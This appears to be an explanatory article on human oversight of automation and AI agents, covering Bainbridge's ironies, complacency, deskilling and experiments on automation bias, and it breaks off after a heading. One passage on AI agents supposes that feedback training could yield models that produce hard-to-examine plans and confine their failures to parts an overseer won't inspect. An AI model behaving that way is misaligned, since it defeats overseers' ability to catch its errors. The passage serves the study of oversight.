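# Human oversight of automated decision systems and the skills it requires

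## What an overseer of an automated system does

Human oversight is the work of monitoring an automated system and intervening when needed to reduce the harm it may do. The overseer may be a pilot watching an autopilot, a radiologist checking software that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan, or a programmer reading code that an AI system wrote overnight. These systems all fit the definition of automation in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard: a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. Researchers have doubted that people can oversee such systems reliably since at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest parts of the work and gives them less practice at it.

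The overseer's job took shape in process plants and cockpits. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots, described it as a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from the episode. According to a 1990s report by the US National Academies, the subtle effects of automation on human performance, familiar from a decade of cockpit research, had also appeared in medicine, ground transport, process control and shipping. Decision software brought the same arrangement into offices and hospitals, where it produces a score or a recommendation instead of moving machinery. The latest case is AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work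 with coding agents and had to expand Sheridan's five stages to seven. The new scheme separates out waiting, reviewing finished work, fixing things by hand, and updating the standing instructions that agents reuse.

Companies differ widely in how much work they have handed to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employee-directed agents did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked in August 2026. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But Anthropic sells these agents and has rebuilt its own workflows around them, so its figures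 are probably at the high end of the range. Among 501 executives whom the consultancy Deloitte surveyed, only about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and 42% were still testing a small number, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

### Terms of art

Researchers, engineers and lawyers have a shared vocabulary for the overseer's situation, though they use some of it loosely.

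| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Monitoring an automated system and intervening when needed, in order to reduce the harm it may do | An air traffic controller checks the routes that software recommends and rejects an unsafe one |
| Overseer | The person whose assigned task is to monitor a system and correct, override or stop it | A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with AI help |
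| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect | A caseworker has to sign every benefit refusal that software proposes |
| Override | An overseer's decision to replace or reject a system's output | A recruiter invites an applicant whom the software scored low |
| Automation complacency | Checking a system less than its real error rate and the stakes call for | A pilot stops scanning the instruments because the autopilot has behaved for years |
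| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A doctor sees "no bleeding" on the screen and skips the images |
| Out of the loop | The state of an overseer who no longer follows what the system is doing and so is slow to notice and correct a failure | An alarm sounds and a plant operator needs ten minutes to work out which valves the controller has shut |
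| Deskilling | The loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice after a system takes over the task | An accountant can no longer do a reconciliation she did by hand for years |
| Failure to acquire skill | Never learning a skill because a system did the task during the years of training | A junior programmer has never traced a fault without an agent |
| AI agent | An AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software tools | A coding agent plans a change, edits ten files and runs the tests |
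| Provider and deployer | In EU law, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the body that uses it | The firm that sells scan-reading software, and the hospital that runs it |

An overseer is complacent if they check a system less often than its error rate and the consequences of its errors warrant. Rarely checking a nearly faultless system is reasonable when little is at stake, so a low rate of checking doesn't by itself show complacency.

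The term "human in the loop" is narrower than people tend to assume. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a five-level scale of automation that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the first level, the person does everything. At the second, the system advises and the person decides. At the third, the system decides but the person must agree. At the fourth, the system acts unless the person vetoes, and at the fifth, the person has no part. A person with only a veto is outside the loop in the strict sense, because the output takes effect unless somebody notices a problem in time.

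### Which part of the task the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They first judge a proposal by its effects on the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

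Software that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull is a good test case, partly because it is in ordinary use. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined one such product at a British company whose radiologists report urgent scans remotely for dozens of hospitals. The details below of how such a product works come from a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026).

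- Acquiring information is almost fully automatic. The software takes in the image series and corrects for differences between slices and for artefacts. It can fail quietly here: if a scan never reaches the AI server, no flag appears, and a radiologist may take the missing flag for an all-clear.
- Analysis is automatic too. The model computes a probability of bleeding and marks the suspect region with a box or a heat map. The radiologist can still repeat this step, because the original images are on the screen.
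- Choosing splits in two. The software reorders the reading list by itself so that suspected bleeds come first, but the diagnosis stays with the radiologist.
- Acting stays mostly manual. Some products draft the wording of the report; the radiologist edits and signs it, and alerts the neurosurgeons.

Automating just the order in which scans are read can be very useful. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

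The software also makes errors that someone has to catch. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2024) compared a product called Viz.ai ICH with neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 consecutive scans at one institution, 9.2% of which showed bleeding. The software found 85% of the bleeds and correctly left 98% of the clear scans unflagged. At those rates, 92 scans in a batch of 1,000 show bleeding; the software flags 78 of these, misses 14, and raises a false alarm on about 18 others. The overseer therefore has to reject roughly one flag in five, which is manageable, and find 14 missed bleeds among some 904 unflagged scans, or one in 65, which is much duller and harder. The software found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain. A radiologist has some idea where to look for missed bleeds if their training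 covers these differences as well as how to operate the software.

The four functions are useful for describing a system, but it is less certain how well they predict people's behavior around it. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions do not fit well with what observers find in real life.

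### What oversight is for, and where it happens

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and its twenty authors include psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers.

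The definition requires oversight to be deliberate, which excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd. Someone must hold the role, be trained for it and have a position in the organisation that allows them to act. The definition also counts oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature under every output therefore doesn't show that oversight is effective until someone has counted the errors that got through.

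On this account, monitoring is a search for cues. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring can fail because a confidence score is hidden from the overseer, or because the score is badly calibrated and misleads them. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be possible without too much time or effort. A radiologist with a full list and a target for turnaround times may spot a doubtful result and still not get a second opinion.

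Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, in rising order of difficulty.

*Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the AI server goes down, the radiologists read the list unaided. Even this can be hard when the system rarely fails. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR took part in a European project on this problem in airliners, and its *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* describes how hard it is for crews to move from monitoring very reliable systems to making decisions with full authority.

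*Error detection* requires more of the overseer, because the system runs normally and the faulty output looks like any other. The overseer has to notice the error and decide whether to override the output. The 14 missed bleeds are examples of this kind of failure.

*Synergy* means that people override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that people and system together do better than either would alone. Here the overseer's own mistakes also count, since a person who "corrects" a right answer adds a harm that the software had avoided. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), a study of 682 trauma patients, found that bleeding-detection software and junior radiologists together outperformed each on their own. Synergy is not the usual result, however. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did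 better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. A hospital that hopes for synergy should therefore measure it in its own department before relying on it.

The framework also separates oversight into layers, according to who watches what and over how long. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects the report on the current patient. In the *systemic* layer, senior radiologists, safety officers and system designers review many cases together, looking at alert rates, clusters of overrides and signs that accuracy is drifting. They can have the model retrained or restrict it to certain patients. In the *compliance* layer, compliance officers and regulators check the system against law and contract, and they can demand changes or withdraw its certification. One layer is seldom enough. For example, a radiologist who catches a missed ventricular bleed sees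 a single bad output, and it takes someone reviewing thousands of scans to see that the software misses more than half of these bleeds.

These layers are roles, and one person may hold several. The radiologist who uses the software to get through the list usually also oversees the software in real time, so she is checking a tool that her own speed depends on.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. The hiring template revealed a risk that neither of two formal overseers would take responsibility. This finding is useful, but the co-authors completed the templates themselves, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using them do less harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that developers would then need to build in limits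 before deployment.

### On whom the demands fall

Designers decide what to leave to people. Some of these decisions are major, such as whether software may reorder a reading list without a radiologist's approval. Others look trivial, such as how many clicks it takes to get from a flag to the original image, or how many false alarms a radiologist must dismiss in a shift. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the user interface as a way for designers to make effective oversight easier while keeping the benefits of automation. Designers can also make oversight impossible, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

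Legislators decide what designers and employers *must* leave to people, as the EU did when its AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems. It is far harder to write a test of whether a person can do the job than to require by law that one be present, and Gaube and colleagues count such criteria among the field's unsolved problems.

The public is subject to the decisions but mostly sees neither the system nor the overseer. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A rejected applicant sees none of this, so to contest the result she would have to learn that software had scored her, suspect the transcript, and reach someone with the authority to set the score aside. If she succeeds,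 she may also help others. In the head CT example, compliance officers learn that a system is failing partly from patients' negligence claims.

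## Theories of why supervision gets harder as automation improves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant may make its operators matter more, though an engineer might expect them to matter less. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Bainbridge worked at University College London and studied how people run industrial processes. Her five-page paper contains no experiment of her own and draws on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks.

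### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with the designers. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. Mostly they have to watch that the system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

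Taking over from an automated system requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, and the output settles there smoothly. A beginner has to wait to see what each adjustment does, so the output swings back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner after taking the controls, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

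Finding the fault takes knowledge as well, which people gain by running the process and seeing what their actions do. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people don't remember much of what they never use. The first generation of overseers loses skill after moving from manual control. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of these former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

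Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An overseer who has to act soon after an alarm has had no such preparation and must decide with very little information. Researchers later called this being out of the loop.

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

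The more serious problem is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgment would be good enough to check the computer.

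Exam scores suggest how the same problem could arise with AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, compares results on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly and the leading model about 94%, though the piece acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. At face value, these figures mean that the expert is right and the model wrong on at most 6 questions in 100, while the reverse is true on at least 29. An expert who overrode the model whenever they disagreed would make the results much worse, so she would need some other sign of which answers to doubt. However, checking a worked answer can be easier than producing one, so the scores don't show that her task is impossible.

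Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for the people doing it, because it is very boring, carries a lot of responsibility, and gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### Her remedies, and the trouble with them

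Bainbridge recognizes that automation can help. She cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. She proposes remedies for systems in which a person still has to take over, and she is frank about the difficulties with these remedies.

Alarms can direct the operator to the right part of the plant, but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" therefore recommends that automation watch for unusual movements in the process and make its own failures obvious. If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

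Bainbridge's advice on when operators should take over depends on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so it has to be kept stable. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. When there is slightly more time, operators can use responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator.

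To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control seemed "laughable". Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training must also teach general strategies for handling the unexpected. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice at work.

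Employers usually buy automation to save on labour, so the need for more training is unwelcome. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch (2017) explains that training costs money and brings in none, which gives companies little reason to do more than the regulator requires. Strauch, who had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that designers kept adding functions faster than companies could train people to use them, and that good automation could hide a weak operator's shortcomings. He also cites an airline that discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally, the opposite of what Bainbridge had recommended.

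Strauch expects the ironies of automation to last as long as nobody can promise a system without faults, because regulators and the public will keep demanding a human operator. An earlier review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Yet Strauch also reports that accidents had become rarer. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but when he wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, safety oversight and training, among other things. The overseer's position can therefore get worse while the system as a whole gets safer, so a theory of why supervision gets harder doesn't by itself predict how safe the system will be.

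### The objection that variability is an asset

Bainbridge wrote mostly about what operators lose. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think the whole field has been too preoccupied with human weakness. They argue that since Paul Fitts compared people with machines in 1951, human factors engineers have treated people as unreliable components and tried to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and automation. But work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people actually do it. Systems function because people vary what they do to fill this gap, and trying to suppress that variation can widen the gap.

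In a 1996 study of operating rooms, Cook and Woods described a new monitoring system that didn't suit the way anaesthetic teams followed rapid changes in blood pressure during heart bypass operations. Before each procedure, the staff went through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, assigning labels and calling up a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to set it up again every time. A manager who judged the staff only by compliance with the standard setup would have missed that this routine made the system usable.

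This is a good reason not to count every departure from procedure as an error, and oversight depends on one such departure, overriding the system. But it is a weaker objection to Bainbridge than it first appears. The anaesthetic teams could improvise because they handled patients and equipment every day. Her out-of-practice operator also varies what he does, and he makes the process oscillate. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variability "within acceptable limits". Their argument is strongest against training that only drills people in fixed responses, which Bainbridge also opposed.

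### Attention as a limited supply

Skill is of little help to an overseer who isn't paying attention to the system. Vigilance research concerns people watching a single dull task, but most overseers also have other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a single attention-based account of both complacency and automation bias. On their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. The automated task gets less of it because it usually runs well unattended, whereas neglecting the manual tasks has visible effects.

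If someone skips a check and nothing bad follows, they have a little more reason to skip the next one, which can strengthen the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness". *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance that uses a network of simple units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying the automation's reliability and of occasionally returning control to the operator. Since the network had no motives, ordinary learning may be enough to produce complacency, even in people who aren't lazy. However, the simulation's match with the findings doesn't prove that people work the same way.

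The two accounts call for different remedies. If oversight fails because people watch a dull display for too long, shorter watches should help. If it fails because other tasks compete for attention, an overseer may neglect the system in the first ten minutes of a busy shift, and removing other work would help more than a break. The half-hour limit also shouldn't be applied to every kind of oversight, since some overseers, such as a radiologist who opens a new scan every few minutes, regularly have something new to examine.

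### When it is rational not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Nobody can watch every instrument at once, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher first has to work out how often the operator should look at each instrument.

A simple rule makes the idea concrete. A check is worth making when

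p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that an output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that d is 0.6, the loss is 1,000 euros and a check takes 5 euros' worth of time. If the system errs in 2% of cases, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12 euros on average, so the overseer should make it. If engineers improve the system until it errs in 0.1% of cases, the check is worth only 0.60 euros, and paying 5 for it would be wasteful. With these numbers the break-even error rate is about 0.8%. An overseer who stops checking as the system improves past that point may be doing exactly what she should.

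This holds only if L includes everyone's losses. Suppose a wrong decision costs 20,000 euros, of which 1,000 falls on the company and the rest on the person it decides about, such as a rejected applicant. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the check is worth 0.001 × 0.6 × 20,000 = 12 euros to society, but it is worth only 0.60 euros to the company and costs it 5. An overseer who saves time on the check is therefore acting sensibly by the company's accounts, but is complacent given the total loss at stake. Making the company pay for more of that loss would change its calculation, while telling the overseer to be more vigilant would not.

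To apply the rule, she also has to know the error rate, p. She learns it mostly by checking, so if she stops, she may not notice that an update or a new kind of case has raised it. This is a good reason to keep checking a random sample even when no single check is worth the effort.

Researchers have tried to calculate the best pattern of checking for a particular task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measures how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. By this measure, people with constantly reliable automation in earlier experiments monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient with time, which doesn't fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring. The best pattern of glances in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability,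 whereas the error rate matters a great deal in the simple rule. So whether monitoring counts as complacent or sensible depends partly on how the researcher models the task.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, but point out that the person supervising it then knows less about what it is doing. Her choice can be reasonable and still leave nobody able to catch an error.

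### A simple model of fading skill

The checking rule treats d, the chance of finding an error, as fixed. If Bainbridge is right, it falls as the overseer loses practice. The following model is only an illustration, with invented rates. Let full skill be 1. Each month a person loses 10% of whatever skill she has, and regains 0.1 × (1 − a) through practice, where a is the share of the work that the system does:

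skill next month = 0.9 × skill now + 0.1 × (1 − a)

Someone who does all the work herself has a = 0, and she gains as much skill each month as she loses. If the system takes over 90% of the work, she regains only 0.01 a month. Her skill falls to 0.91 after one month and keeps falling towards 0.1, where gains and losses balance again.

| Person | Share automated | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In the long run |
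|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, starting at 1 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Expert, starting at 1 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Newcomer, starting at 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Newcomer, starting at 0 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The expert and the newcomer who work with 90% automation eventually reach the same level of skill. An employer would notice a difference only in the first couple of years, while the expert still has extra skill to lose. Bainbridge described this situation, in which a plant seems to manage well because its overseers learned the work before it was automated.

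The two models can be combined by assuming that the overseer's chance of finding an error is 0.6 times her skill. In the earlier example, the system errs in 2% of cases, each error causes a loss of 1,000 euros, and each check costs 5 euros. At first, each check is worth 12 euros. After ten months at 90% automation, her skill is about 0.41 and her chance of finding an error about 0.25, so a check is worth just under 5 euros, less than it costs. Checking is no longer worthwhile because she has become worse at finding errors, even though the system makes as many as before. A manager who saw only that she had stopped checking couldn't tell whether her skill had declined or the system had improved.

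The model treats skill as a single quantity, although steering a process and diagnosing a fault are different abilities. It also assumes that reviewing the system's work provides no practice, which is probably too pessimistic for a radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the software's result.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Skill and attention are not all that an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person must have in order to do so. They arrive at four conditions:

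- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would bring about. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
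- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override in order to do harm.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a sufficient degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open because it depends on the setting. They also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A company therefore can't fairly blame an overseer for missing something she had no means of knowing or changing.

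People seem to sense some of this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a meaningful choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already mostly cover. They add that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if she can be at all. The drawback is that their definition describes a person at one moment, while competence takes years to build and can fade slowly. An overseer may meet all four conditions on the day the system goes live and fail two of them three years later, even though her authority, screen and instructions haven't changed.

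The list is most useful for identifying which condition a given arrangement damages. Time pressure reduces both knowledge and power, because the chance to override may pass before the person has understood the problem. If the overseer is also the manager who must fill a post with the apparently strongest candidates, her intentions conflict. Accountability can make her more attentive, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output pass because she can't explain her doubts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* extends this analysis to job design, on the reasoning that varied and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. These links are mostly based on reasoning rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say many of them need empirical research.

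### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Bainbridge's operator watched a controller that followed fixed rules. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that AI agents make supervision even harder because they choose their own steps. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third works at the research institute Data & Society. Their article is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

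One theory is that "oversight degrades the overseer". On this account, someone has to supervise agents as they work because testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, and a reviewer who sees only the finished output will miss some errors. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who has a job to finish. She gets a long, fast stream of plans, tool calls and requests for permission, and after enough of these she approves them without paying close attention. Meanwhile, she does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge and critical habits she would need to judge it.

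The newest part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so that a model produces more of what people approve. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers count her approvals as successes, training can push the model towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to examine critically, and her oversight gets worse again. By contrast, the controller in a 1983 process plant didn't change in response to its operator's boredom. An agent that could predict its overseer's habits might even confine its failures to the parts of its work that its overseer won't inspect.

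Some evidence supports the parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they call the loop "potential" and give no example of anyone observing all of it, from approvals by tired reviewers through retraining to a model that is harder to oversee. Developers could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

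"Oversight degrades the overseer" is also a stronger claim than the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite supports. Much of that evidence is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not people assigned to check a system. In the skill model above, people lose skill because they stop doing the work, so someone who oversees a system in the mornings and does the same work by hand in the afternoons might lose very little. The slogan fits best where using and overseeing a system are the same job, as for a programmer with a coding agent, which is the case Mitchell and colleagues have in mind.

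### Which skills can people safely give up?

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people have given up many skills to machines without regret, and may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by learning new skills. They reply that the comparison is poor because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. This second reply is weaker because nobody has measured how fast people adapt.

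Supervising agents does require new skills. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed had to maintain standing instructions for their agents, work that hardly existed before. It is less clear whether these skills replace the old ones as a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This could be a sensible new way of working or a form of complacency, and someone would have to count the faults the developers missed to determine which.

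The World Economic Forum piece proposes testing whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This test is too strict in some cases. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a calculator's answer is ten times too large, because a rough estimate requires much less skill than the full calculation. The test seems about right for the piece's example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may be less able to notice a strategic omission. Nothing on the page shows her that a clause is missing, so she has to know what a good contract would contain, which she learned by drafting contracts.

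It is fairly safe to let a skill go if there is an easier way to catch the errors that doesn't depend on it, or if the process can stop without harm until someone who still has the skill arrives. Bainbridge set the second condition for automatic shutdown. Otherwise, an organisation has to maintain the skill somewhere. Not every overseer needs it, but a few specialists are a safeguard only if they keep practising and the others can recognise when to call them. Bainbridge similarly noted that the supervisor whom an unskilled monitor is supposed to call also gets out of practice.

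### How large, and how fast

None of these theories gives the size or speed of the effects. In the skill model, an expert's skill falls to about 0.35 after a year at 90% automation because the assumed monthly rate is 10%. With a rate of 2% for both loss and practice, her skill would still be 0.81 after a year and would take more than five years to fall to 0.35. The long-run level is the same, but at the slower rate an employer has time to try several training programmes instead of needing one now. Only measurements of real skill loss can show which rate is more accurate, and the rate probably differs between tasks such as flying an aircraft and reading a contract.

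These theories also don't establish whether weaker oversight causes more harm. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases and its overseer catches 60% of the errors, so eight errors per 1,000 cases get through. If a better system errs in 0.1% of cases and its deskilled overseer catches 20% of the errors, only 0.8 per 1,000 get through, and the public is better protected despite the weaker oversight. This could explain how flying became safer while the ironies of automation persisted. But the better system may have eliminated the routine errors and left the rare, serious ones. If the remaining errors do, on average, more than ten times as much damage as the earlier ones, total harm has increased.

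## Experiments on monitoring automation and following its advice

Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured how many of a system's errors people catch, first with volunteers at simple flight simulators and more recently with doctors who consult chatbots. In most of these experiments, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, either because they planted the errors or because they have the right answers, and they count how often participants notice.

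### Constant and variable reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For the others, it alternated between the high and low shares every ten minutes.

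After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability alternated. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This fits the attention account of complacency, in which manual tasks draw people's attention away from the automated one.

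The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, and they had good reason to watch it. The result therefore counts slightly against the idea that people check about as often as the error rate warrants. Perhaps the alternating routine kept people alert because it kept surprising them. If so, the consistent performance that designers naturally aim for would leave people less alert.

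The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Missed events and wrong directives

Unlike the 1993 experiment, one published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included a group that worked without automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone.

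Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and six times it made a recommendation that the other instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3%). Any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one, so a miss means the student didn't react at all. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

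Participants relied on the aid even though they believed it was wrong about one time in five. On average, they put its reliability in giving notice of events at 81%, when it was actually 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports several explanations from Skitka and her colleagues that don't require high trust: people prefer the option that takes the least mental effort, they try less hard when they share a task, and they tend to obey whatever seems to be in authority.

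Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A written test of their knowledge would therefore not have predicted what they did.

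Still, the aid helped Skitka's students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The students caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but responded incorrectly to about 5 of the events on which it was right, so their own judgment raised the score by only about two-thirds of a point.

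### Better routine work, worse recovery

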